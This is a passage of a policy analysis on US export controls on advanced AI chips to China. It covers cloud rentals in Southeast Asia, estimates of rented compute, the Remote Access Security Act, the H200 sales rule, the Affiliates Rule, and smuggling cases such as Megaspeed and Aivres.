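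These deals differ enormously in size. The table converts them into H100-equivalents, counting a B200 as 2.5 H100s and assuming that each Malaysian server holds eight H100s. It shows how long each group of chips would need for a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's (3 × 10^24 operations) and for one of 10^26 operations, assuming that each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

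| Customer and place | Chips | H100-equivalents | DeepSeek V3 | 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | about 2,400 | 2,400 | 36 days | 1,200 days |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,750 | 15 days | 500 days |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | 2 days | 77 days |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | 1 day | 32 days |

INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could train a model like DeepSeek V3 from scratch in about two weeks, so even this fairly small rental was significant. Tan mentions the argument that the chips were enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one, which is true of the largest models. ByteDance's planned cluster would have exceeded Malaysia's entire three-year allowance under ordinary licences in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was about 50,000 H100s.

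Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest large language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tan. TechSpot's sources describe a steady move abroad from April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China. The tighter rule on sales therefore seems to have increased demand for rentals. Chinese companies have also reportedly discussed renting systems with Rubin chips, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell.

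Tan counts at least 11 Chinese state-linked organisations that also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. The military argument for controls is stronger for these customers than for a chatbot developer, although a university among them might want only a few chips for ordinary research.

### Kimi K3 and the Thai connection

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and of using the same kind remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department.

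The accusation combines importing the chips into China without a licence, which would have been a crime, with using them in Thailand over a network, which would generally have been lawful. It also leaves unclear how many chips Moonshot used in Thailand and whether it used them to train K3. K3 is therefore weak evidence about how much chip rental contributes to Chinese AI, even though it had a large effect on policy.

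A few days later BIS's enforcement staff began a review of how Chinese AI companies were getting Nvidia chips abroad. They drew up one list of countries with black markets that sent chips to China, and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for enforcement staff because it covered lawful business. The Commerce Department had meanwhile shelved several draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand to reduce the risk of diversion.

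### How much compute Chinese companies rent

No public register records these rentals, so researchers have to estimate the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips available to Chinese companies from four sources. It counts them in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's.

| Source of compute | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
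| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

(ChinaTalk does not describe the range for rented chips as a 90 percent range, though it used a similar method.)

To estimate the rental figure, ChinaTalk listed known and reported projects and gave each a range of possible sizes. A cluster that Oracle is building for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, is the biggest uncertainty. INF Tech's range is narrow because reporters had established the number of chips. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. A computer then picked a random value from every range, calculated the total, and repeated this many times. The median total was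 about a million. This method shows how the uncertainties combine, but the result depends on how well the researcher chose the ranges.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates an upper limit on what Chinese companies could rent. About 20 million H100-equivalents of American-designed AI chips had been sold since 2022. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't run clouds left 16 million. After subtracting what American AI laboratories use and making further adjustments, King estimated that about 9 million were available to rent. Adding up press reports gave 670,000, which King considers closer to what Chinese companies actually rent if the reports are accurate.

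The two central figures are fairly close, but they aren't independent, because both are based heavily on press reports of the same large projects. Some of those reports describe plans, so the totals may include chips that aren't running yet.

The effect on China's total compute is even less certain. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, uses King's lower figure to say that rental could increase China's compute by at least 60 percent in 2026. That implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without rental, whereas ChinaTalk's figures imply 1.8 million. If China has 1.8 million, the same 670,000 rented chips would add only 37 percent.

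ChinaTalk published a second estimate the next day, which Nick Corvino based on how much compute China's AI industry needed. He calculated that running existing AI services required about 431,000 H100-equivalents and that training required another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. He assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips were working at any moment, with the rest in transit, idle or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives about 2.8 million, almost exactly the total from the first study.

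The match is less impressive than it looks because the total depends on the share of chips assumed to be working. At 10 percent, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. Corvino's method also doesn't separate rented chips from others. The Tencent and ByteDance deals alone come to about 127,500 H100-equivalents, almost as much as his figure for all dedicated training in China. Either Chinese companies train more than he estimated, or they are renting many chips for other work or for future growth.

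The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance suggest that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk's first article questions this because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Delay matters much less between Beijing and Johor than between chips working on the same model, because the chips constantly exchange results, while an engineer can start a training run and wait for it to finish. China's restrictions on sending personal data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as one reader of the article pointed out. They make it harder to train a model abroad on Chinese customers' records, but a developer can still use public text from the web.

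Even with rented chips, Chinese laboratories are short of compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, from May 2026, reports that shortages were holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. So rental has weakened the chip controls without making them useless.

### Whether renting a chip is an export

BIS's 2009 position that renting out computing power is not an export still stood. IAPS cites further opinions from 2011 and 2014 to show that the agency does not think it can control cloud services.

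BIS still has power over the chips themselves. If a Malaysian cloud firm wants 5,000 more Blackwells, BIS can require a licence for the shipment and make it a condition that no Chinese company uses them. Tan says BIS had this authority throughout but had not used it. BIS has since used it, in a rule issued in November 2026. Licensing shipments gives BIS little power over a cloud firm that already has all the chips it needs.

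Export controls are harder to apply to data centres in the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a company in Virginia for use there, it exports nothing, even if the company has a foreign parent. BIS therefore can't use an export licence to control who rents the chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that a Chinese company may even build its own data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer other countries because American officials can watch them more easily in the United States. If BIS restricted only foreign data centres, some customers might accept the extra scrutiny and switch to American ones.

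### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has tried to settle the question by extending export law to cover remote access. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. A committee approved a new version, H.R. 2683, by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026.

The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item covered by US export law, over a network and from somewhere other than the item's location. Such use counts only if the commerce secretary decides it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes negligent as well as deliberate access, though the bill does not make criminal convictions easier.

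The bill would insert "remote access" alongside exports throughout the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law from which BIS takes most of its powers. BIS could then require licences for chip rentals, including those inside the United States, and punish companies that broke the rules. The bill would not itself ban Chinese companies from renting chips, and an administration could still choose not to restrict rentals. The commerce secretary would have to tell two congressional committees about planned rules but would not need their approval.

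Supporters argued that the bill would make the rules consistent. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat, blamed President Trump for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it, and said that House members would be telling him to do more by voting for the bill.

The Senate's bill, S. 3519, is narrower. It covers remote users located or headquartered in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, as well as those countries' governments and anyone under their jurisdiction. The House bill applies to any foreign person, although one of its cosponsors described it to his colleagues as if it had a similar list of countries.

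The two bills also cover different kinds of cloud service. The Senate's applies only to infrastructure as a service, meaning rented servers. IAPS points out that a Chinese company could fall outside the bill by using a platform as a service, in which the cloud firm manages the servers and provides training tools. The company would supply the same data and get the same model. IAPS therefore wants the Senate to include platforms in its bill.

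The House bill appears to go further and cover finished software used over a network, which could let BIS control foreigners' use of American AI models as well as chips. IAPS sees a risk in giving the government such broad power over ordinary software, but also an opportunity for Congress to clarify what BIS may do with models.

By July 2026 the Senate was considering the bill, and the chip newsletter *Weekly* predicted it would pass. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still described it as forthcoming. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

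### H200s for China

The day after the House debated the bill, BIS released a rule that made it easier to sell chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says the two developments sent mixed signals about U.S. goals.

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse such sales with a decision on each application. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within those limits, but Blackwell chips do not.

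The rule limits total sales as well as the type of chip. For each product, the total computing power exported to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that the rule could permit up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year.

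BIS also included customer checks. For example, if Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud firm in Shanghai, it must send BIS a description of how the firm checks its customers. It must also list any customers expected to use the chips remotely who are in China or one of seven other places, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parents are.

The Shanghai firm must prevent military users and companies on the Entity List from using the chips. It must not give them remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips either, so a military laboratory can't ask a permitted company to train a model and then use that model online. The weights of any model trained on the chips may go only to users named in the application, unless BIS approves others.

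These conditions cover the two ways a cloud customer can pass on the benefit of a chip, by sharing the computing power or by sharing the finished model. They do this more thoroughly than the January 2024 proposal on customer checks, which mainly required cloud firms to collect information. But Nvidia depends on the Shanghai firm for most of the facts. A description of customer checks doesn't show that anyone carries them out, and the list covers only the customers the firm expects when it applies. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications, but American officials can inspect a data centre in China only if the Chinese government cooperates.

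There could be no evidence of compliance until chips were delivered, and Chinese demand was uncertain. ChinaTalk left H200 orders out of its count in 2026 because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be held up by regulators. Tan describes Beijing's response as lukewarm because Beijing was pressing companies to use Chinese chips. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* finds that Chinese commentators feared another sudden ban like the one on the H20 in April 2025. King cites reports that BIS capped licences at 75,000 chips per customer. American law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders can't compare a firm's list of remote users with its actual customers.

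The H200 rule also treated sales to Chinese companies more strictly abroad than in China. BIS would consider an application to send H200s to Alibaba in Shanghai, but it would still presume refusal for an Alibaba subsidiary in Malaysia. If the subsidiary rented the same chips from an independent Malaysian firm, nobody needed a licence for the rental. The subsidiary could also rent the faster Blackwells, which Alibaba could not buy anywhere.

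### The case for restricting rental

People who want to restrict rental argue that it makes no sense for the United States to ban the sale of a chip but allow its rental. Cloud computing is good enough for training leading models and analysing intelligence, though it can't replace a chip inside a drone. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, renting is also the largest source of AI compute for Chinese companies. It may be larger than smuggling, even if smuggling reached 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, the higher median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

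Rental can also reduce what the United States gains by offering chips for sale, because Chinese officials have less reason to make concessions for H200s if Chinese companies can rent Blackwells in Johor. American AI companies have a commercial complaint too, since rented American chips help their Chinese competitors catch up.

Some of these arguments depend on who the customer is, since a ban on all rental would also stop a hospital from training a model to read X-rays. Supporters of a ban can answer, as BIS did in 2022, that civilian and military users in China are hard to tell apart.

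### The case for allowing it

Nvidia and others argue that renting keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, because a team that writes its software for Nvidia's chips has less reason to make it work on Huawei's. Nvidia says it has already lost the Chinese market because of export controls, and has warned that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". The company profits from these rentals, since Chinese demand helps pay for data centres across Southeast Asia. Tan also notes that Chinese suppliers still had very few chips to export in 2026.

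The strongest argument for allowing rental is still Egan and Heim's 2023 point that a rental can be ended but an exported chip can't be recalled. Tan adds that the United States can use the threat of a cut-off only once, which is a reason to wait until it matters most. However, a cut-off doesn't take back the models a customer has already trained. The engineers who went to Malaysia needed their 300 servers only until their model was finished, and the longer the United States waits, the more model weights Chinese companies can bring home.

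Renting could also let American intelligence agencies learn what Chinese laboratories are doing, because US surveillance law allows the government to collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. But many of the known rentals are with Malaysian, Japanese or Singaporean firms, and Alibaba hid its name behind a shell company even though the arrangement was lawful. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. In August 2026, BIS was still working out which countries hosted Chinese customers. Customer checks could make rentals visible, but the public record does not show that they had done so, though officials may have classified information.

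Restrictions would also cause diplomatic problems. When BIS extended its controls to companies majority-owned by listed Chinese firms in 2025, China responded by broadly restricting rare earth exports, and both sides then suspended the measures. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American weapons need. Malaysia and its neighbours would lose business and might resent American officials deciding whom their data centres may serve. Tan also doubts that BIS, which already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware, could oversee thousands of cloud contracts.

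### What evidence would decide it

The most useful missing number is how many chip-hours Chinese companies rent, broken down by customer and chip type. If the total were near King's lower figure and most of it served shopping recommendations or small research projects, a broad ban would achieve little relative to its drawbacks. If a few Chinese laboratories were doing most of their largest training runs abroad, the case for restricting those runs would be very strong. Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security wants compulsory customer checks whether or not Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. These checks would help both sides of the argument by supplying the missing number.

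It would also help to know what a laboratory does when it loses its rented chips. It might train smaller models, which would mean the restriction works. It might instead buy smuggled Nvidia chips or switch to Huawei's, and the United States would then lose whatever influence it had over the laboratory while slowing it only a little. Comparing laboratories that depend heavily on foreign data centres with those that train mostly in China, before and after a restriction, would answer this better than counting rented chips, because the count could fall while the same companies found compute elsewhere.

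Supporters of keeping rental as a threat would have to show that American officials can identify the real customer behind a foreign contract and persuade the data centre to cut that customer off before a training run is complete. A test on a few large contracts would show whether that is possible. The threat has little value if officials need longer to find the customer than the customer needs to train a model.

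## Subsidiaries, front companies and resellers, 2025 and 2026

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia usually breaks no American rule, because somebody else owns the chips. To obtain chips of its own, it needs a buyer that the rules don't cover, such as a subsidiary that isn't on a US export restriction list, or one that lies, such as a front company or a dishonest reseller. In September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on its lists, but it suspended the change six weeks later.

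### Inspur and Aivres

BIS put Inspur Group, a Chinese server maker and cloud company, on the Entity List in March 2023 for acquiring American goods to support China's military. At the time, a listing covered only the named company and any part of it that was not "legally distinct". This included a branch office, even one using another name, but a subsidiary was a separate legal person and could keep buying until BIS listed it too.

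BIS took two years to add six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US adds Chinese entities to export restrictions list, including Inspur units* (2025). Kharon (2025), which researches sanctions risks, found tender documents showing that another subsidiary was still getting chipmaking equipment from companies in California, Germany and Britain in the summer of 2024, before BIS listed it. In 2021 the same subsidiary supplied a laser component to an institute of the academy that develops China's nuclear weapons, which was on the Entity List.

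Inspur also had a business in California. After the 2023 listing, the business changed its name to Aivres but kept the same offices and staff, according to IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* investigation. Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion in machines with Blackwell chips.

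The two summaries of the investigation differ on where the servers ended up. IANS says they were diverted to China, which would normally be a crime without a licence. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, says only that they served Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, which servers in a Malaysian data centre could do lawfully. At least one of the supply chains was probably lawful. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2,300 Blackwells INF Tech used in Indonesia came through Aivres, and that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Nvidia says it sells only to well-known partners that work with it to comply with the export rules.

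BIS can't easily close this gap by adding Aivres to the Entity List, which mainly restricts what listed companies may buy or receive. Nvidia's sale of chips to Aivres in California is not an export, and Aivres is the seller when it ships servers to Malaysia. BIS may not be able to list an American company at all, because the underlying statute provides for a list of foreign persons.

### The 50 percent test

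On 29 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the "legally distinct" standard with the ownership test that the Treasury already used for sanctions. The bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, says that listed firms could set up foreign companies faster than officials could identify and list them. Under the rule, any foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. If those owners face different licence terms, the strictest apply, even if they come from the smallest shareholder.

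A chain of holdings shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose Northlake, a listed company, owns 60 percent of Harbour Holdings in Singapore. Harbour owns 30 percent of Southlake Cloud in Malaysia, and a second listed company, Westlake, owns another 20 percent of Southlake. A chip seller would work through the chain from the top:

1. Northlake owns more than half of Harbour, so Harbour is restricted.
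2. Harbour's whole 30 percent stake in Southlake therefore counts, not just Northlake's share of it.
3. Adding Westlake's 20 percent brings the total to exactly 50, so Southlake is restricted too.

The listed companies' economic interest in Southlake is much smaller, at 0.6 × 30 + 20 = 38 percent. If Northlake cuts its stake in Harbour to 49 percent, that interest falls only to 34.7 percent. But Harbour is no longer restricted, so only Westlake's 20 percent counts and Southlake is free to buy. BIS anticipated this problem and told sellers to treat a large minority stake, or shared directors, as a warning sign and check further. It can also list by name a company that falls below the threshold.

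The Affiliates Rule is most demanding when ownership is unclear. If a seller knows that Southlake has a listed owner but can't work out the percentage, it may not assume that the stake is small. The seller must find out the percentage, apply for a licence or identify an exception that covers the sale. Liability is strict, so American authorities can penalise sellers within their reach even for honest mistakes.

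The BIS 50% ownership rule has two large gaps. A front company passes the ownership test if a hired owner holds the shares and none are in Inspur's name, unless someone discovers the arrangement. The rule also would not have covered Aivres, because it applies only to foreign companies (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *New BIS Rule Expands Export Restrictions to Entities 50% Owned by Parties*).

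### Suspended for a truce

After China retaliated by restricting rare earth exports, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea on 30 October 2025 that each side would suspend its new restrictions for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on 10 November. It doesn't mention the agreement and says BIS would keep evaluating the risks from unlisted affiliates during the suspension.

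The affiliates rule was due to return on 10 November 2026. Days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule suspended through 10 January 2027 and gives no reason. The rule had been in force for only six weeks, and a temporary licence allowed some sales to affiliates to continue throughout. Nobody can tell from such a short period whether it would have stopped firms like Inspur from buying through subsidiaries.

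BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications in a year. That number is a poor measure of how many companies the rule covered, because a seller who expects a refusal will usually drop the sale instead of applying.

Kharon points out that, even with the Affiliates Rule suspended, a company acting as an agent or front for a listed firm, to get goods the firm could not buy itself, is still likely to be breaking the law. However, the government now has to show what the company was doing, whereas under the Affiliates Rule it only had to show who owned the company.

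Without an ownership test, BIS has to keep adding names to the Entity List. But CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found no additions after October 2025. Smuggling networks keep switching to new intermediaries, so an unchanged list covers fewer of them each month. For most of the year after the truce, BIS was therefore using neither an ownership test nor new listings against new subsidiaries.

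### Did Chinese subsidiaries get a free year?

The headquarters test has required any foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, listed or not, to have a licence for advanced AI chips since November 2023. In May 2026, officials in Washington were arguing about whether the Trump administration had accidentally switched it off.

The confusion arose because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into another section, where the test became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Exporters could read this to mean that BIS had dropped only the new worldwide requirement, or everything in that section, including the older test.

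On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. It alleged that nothing now kept the best chips from Chinese companies, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the test also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

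BIS says there was never a gap. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that administration officials disagreed about whether there was a gap and whether companies had used it to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) cites lawyers who said the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. China's commerce ministry nevertheless accused the United States of abusing export controls.

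BIS probably has the better legal argument, since the test was in the regulations the whole time, but its own conduct had made the law hard to interpret. Rosenbaum and Levitt note in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had decided that month that the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress before it could formally take effect.

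The guidance also did not require "bona fide" data-centre operators, a term BIS did not define, to stop using or servicing their chips until further notice. Hogan Lovells reads this concession as covering data centres that may have received chips without the required licence. BIS would have had little reason to include it if it were sure that no such chips existed. It may also have been protecting independent operators from a problem their suppliers caused.

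There is no public count of chips that reached Chinese subsidiaries between May 2025 and May 2026. Sellers could face penalties for those sales, but prosecutors would struggle to prove that a seller knowingly broke a rule that officials themselves disagreed about. The sales could therefore go unpunished even if the rule always covered them.

### What C4ADS could trace

C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks using public records, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for traces of restricted Nvidia chips. In September 2026 it described three routes by which the chips probably reach China (C4ADS, 2026).

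Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the suppliers were little-known companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Tenders don't show when a chip entered China, so the suppliers could have imported some of these before the controls covered them.

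The trade data show 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight leading chips. This trade is small compared with the clusters ByteDance rents, but small shipments are easier to miss.

The third route is hidden ownership. C4ADS gives the example of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that gives Alibaba access to its chips in Malaysia. Megaspeed had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by 2025, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

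C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in documents, and the university records cover about six months. The universities paid about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's higher estimate would be worth about $20 billion, more than a thousand times the $15 million that C4ADS traced to universities and through Southeast Asia. The C4ADS study is good evidence that the routes exist, but it can't show how many chips move through each one or whether the total is rising.

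### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed got its Nvidia hardware from Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate, instead of buying directly from Nvidia. Megaspeed served Alibaba from Malaysia, and each link in this chain could be lawful.

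If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was still in China, its purchases needed licences under the headquarters test. If Megaspeed sent chips on to China, that was diversion regardless of who owned the company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it obeys all applicable laws. As of 11 November 2026, neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia faced reported charges, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

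The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official account in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. BIS agents visited Megaspeed that month with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

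*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a less favourable account from the *New York Times*, which had found that the Commerce inquiry stopped after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. Both accounts could be partly true, since Commerce might have heard from the lawyer and also paused because prosecutors asked it to. In both accounts, Commerce was no longer leading the case.

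BIS put Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off. BIS can list a company without a criminal conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a significant risk, so it could have acted much sooner. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying Lutnick had been careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS acted only after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, who is not his relative by any public account and had by then left Megaspeed.

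Critics doubted that Megaspeed's listing on the Entity List would work because it lacked the footnote that extends some entries to foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether the listing covered them. BIS replied that the footnote was unnecessary because its general rules for AI chips already apply to chips made abroad. If BIS is right, Megaspeed can't lawfully receive new chips without a licence, though the listing doesn't take away the billions of dollars' worth it already has.

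### Charges, a guilty plea and a settlement

By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling, according to the Department of Justice. The department didn't say in its statement how many had been convicted. The main cases, and one about chipmaking equipment, had reached very different stages.

| Case | Conduct | Outcome or stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
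| Hao Global, Texas | Exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s | Company and owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Four people, Florida | Allegedly sending 400 A100s to China and trying to send ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s | Charged in November 2025 |
| Three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, New York | Allegedly diverting servers to China, at least $510 million of them in a few weeks of 2025 | Charged in March 2026 |
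| Applied Materials, California | Sending about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China's SMIC through a Korean subsidiary | Paid $252 million in a civil settlement in February 2026 |
| Three men, Singapore | Allegedly lying to suppliers about the users of servers worth about $390 million | Charged with fraud in February 2025 |

The Texas case is the clearest of these because the defendants admitted the conduct. In the New York case, prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers, but they haven't accused the defendants of diverting all of them. They also allege that the group set up non-working replicas in a warehouse so that inspectors would think the real servers were still there. If so, counting the machines would not have revealed that any were missing.

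A government can act against a scheme without adopting the American rule, as Singapore did. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors charged the men with deceiving the companies that supplied the servers. This approach works only if someone lied, so prosecutors couldn't use it against a Singaporean reseller that tells a willing supplier where the servers are going.

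The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the goods, enough to wipe out any profit from a sale. A large company with American assets has to pay, but a front company with no money can close, so the people behind it have more to fear from prison than from a fine. The Justice Department also reports that export penalties are 18 times what they were under the Biden administration, but one or two settlements of this size could account for much of the increase, so smuggling has not necessarily become 18 times riskier.

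### Manus moves to Singapore

A company can also escape a headquarters test by moving its headquarters. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and data analysis, had its main offices in China when the agent became famous in March 2025. That summer the company moved its head office to Singapore and laid off most of its Beijing staff. In December, Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion.

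The American test ignores where a company's founders were born and where its engineers were trained, so a genuine move lawfully changes the company's status. Manus built its product mostly on other companies' models, so access to chips probably mattered less to it than access to American investors and customers. But a laboratory that trains its own models could move for the same legal advantage. Officials would then have to decide whether the company was really run from Singapore or still from Beijing.

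In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. The *Financial Times* reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country. In April the government prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it.

Beijing faced the same difficulty as Washington because the company it wanted to control was now legally based elsewhere. But Beijing still had power over founders who visited China and technology developed there. Under American law, Manus was now based in Singapore, but the move did not free it from Chinese law. Other Chinese founders who want to sell to American buyers may now leave earlier, before they have built anything Beijing would want to keep.

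### Permits in Malaysia, inspectors from Washington

All these American rules depend heavily on what buyers tell sellers. Malaysia's government can check some of this directly because its customs officers control the ports. On 14 July 2025, it began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

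The permit makes an undeclared shipment an offence in Malaysia, so prosecutors there can bring a case without relying on American law or proving that a supplier was deceived. It also gives officials a month to ask questions. But a smuggler who already lies on customs forms won't apply for a permit. The permit also doesn't cover the routes through Vietnam and India that C4ADS found, or chips that stay in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent. Most of C4ADS's trade data comes from before the permit rule, so the study can't show whether the rule reduced shipments.

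BIS inspectors can visit a foreign data centre if the host government agrees, as they did at Megaspeed, but there are too few of them. In 2023 a single officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the agency's budget from $191 million to $235 million for 2026, which should help, although training investigators and posting them abroad takes time.

Inspectors can test a random sample of servers instead of checking every one. ByteDance's planned 36,000 chips in Malaysia would fill 4,500 servers with eight chips each, and reading every serial number at one minute per server would take 75 hours. If 10 percent of the servers were replicas, an inspector who tested 30 at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30). If only 1 percent were replicas, the chance would fall to 26 percent. These odds assume that the inspector switches the servers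 on and that the operator can't prepare for the visit.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require sellers to be able to verify where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill in March 2026. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), that version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including inspections, statements from the company and signals from the chip itself.

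These options differ greatly in how much they rely on the buyer's word. A company's statement that its chips are still in Johor relies on it entirely. An inspection is better, but the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman, who has no legal training, reasonably objects that a predictable audit gives people time to move things. The New York allegations about replica servers support that objection.

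The strongest option measures how long a signal takes to travel. A trusted computer in Singapore sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

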